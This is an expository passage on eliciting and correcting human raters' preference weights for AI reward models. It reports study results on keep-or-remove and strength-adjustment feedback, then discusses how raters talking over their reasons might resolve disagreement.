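The researcher should ask why before deleting the weight. If long responses seemed more accurate to Mara because of their detail, she might reject "length" as a reason but still want the model to reward detail. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) studied people's feedback on a model's explanations of its predictions and found that their corrections were often incomplete and imprecise. For example, people might say that a feature should count for more without saying how much more.

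*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested such corrections in two experiments. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people each made 20 choices between two films they might watch. A language model wrote reasons for choosing various options and condensed them into ten attributes, such as privacy for moral dilemmas and emotional depth for films.

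After each choice, some participants saw what the system inferred about their tastes on three attributes. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table compares models that used this feedback with models that used only the choices. A positive number in the last column means people preferred the summary of their tastes from the model that used feedback.

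| Choices | Type of feedback | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average preference for the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Change the strength | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films | Keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 |
| Films | Change the strength | +2.6 | +1.37 |

A gain of 4.5 points is about one more correct prediction in every 20 choices. The feedback helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, which is the usual situation with preference data. But some of the gain may not come from people's corrections. The inferences they approved were based on their own choices, so the model may have improved because it used those choices twice.

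Choosing the right attributes mattered more than the corrections did. For a third group, which gave no feedback, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a model limited to the ten named attributes with one that used ten random combinations of features. The model with the named attributes was more accurate by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Raters can be asked whether their captured weights look right, but their approval of the revised weights is only weak evidence that those weights are correct. In the third row of the table, people who could keep or remove inferences about films clearly preferred the resulting summary, even though their feedback had not made the predictions any more accurate. A better test is whether the revised weights predict choices the rater has yet to make.

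Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test corrections with people who judge AI responses. They applied only the first part of their method to AI responses, and the 15 attributes it found captured 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Raters may find it harder to correct an account of their tastes that leaves out so much. More concrete statements might help, since requests for shorter answers predicted PRISM ratings but general priorities did not. For example, "You usually prefer the longer answer" could be easier to correct than a percentage for informativeness.

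### Letting raters discuss their reasons

Mara and Tom could also show each other their reasons. Discussion might quickly expose a slip or reveal that they had read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it could also help people with genuine but unsettled views form a clearer opinion, but they did not test this. Lv and colleagues' practice round included a conversation with the lead rater, but that conversation was meant to bring newcomers into line with the researchers' labels, so it is a poor model for a discussion between equals.

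As in Brehmer's experiments, a pair's policies could converge without reducing their disagreement. The pair could also give a joint answer that one of them does not believe. A trial with raters of AI responses would therefore need to collect their private judgments before the discussion, immediately afterwards and again some weeks later, and include a comparison group that rates the same items without talking. If Tom switches to A after Mara points out the line he missed, and still chooses A a month later, the developer can correct his label. If she persuaded him some other way, the developer should keep both votes.
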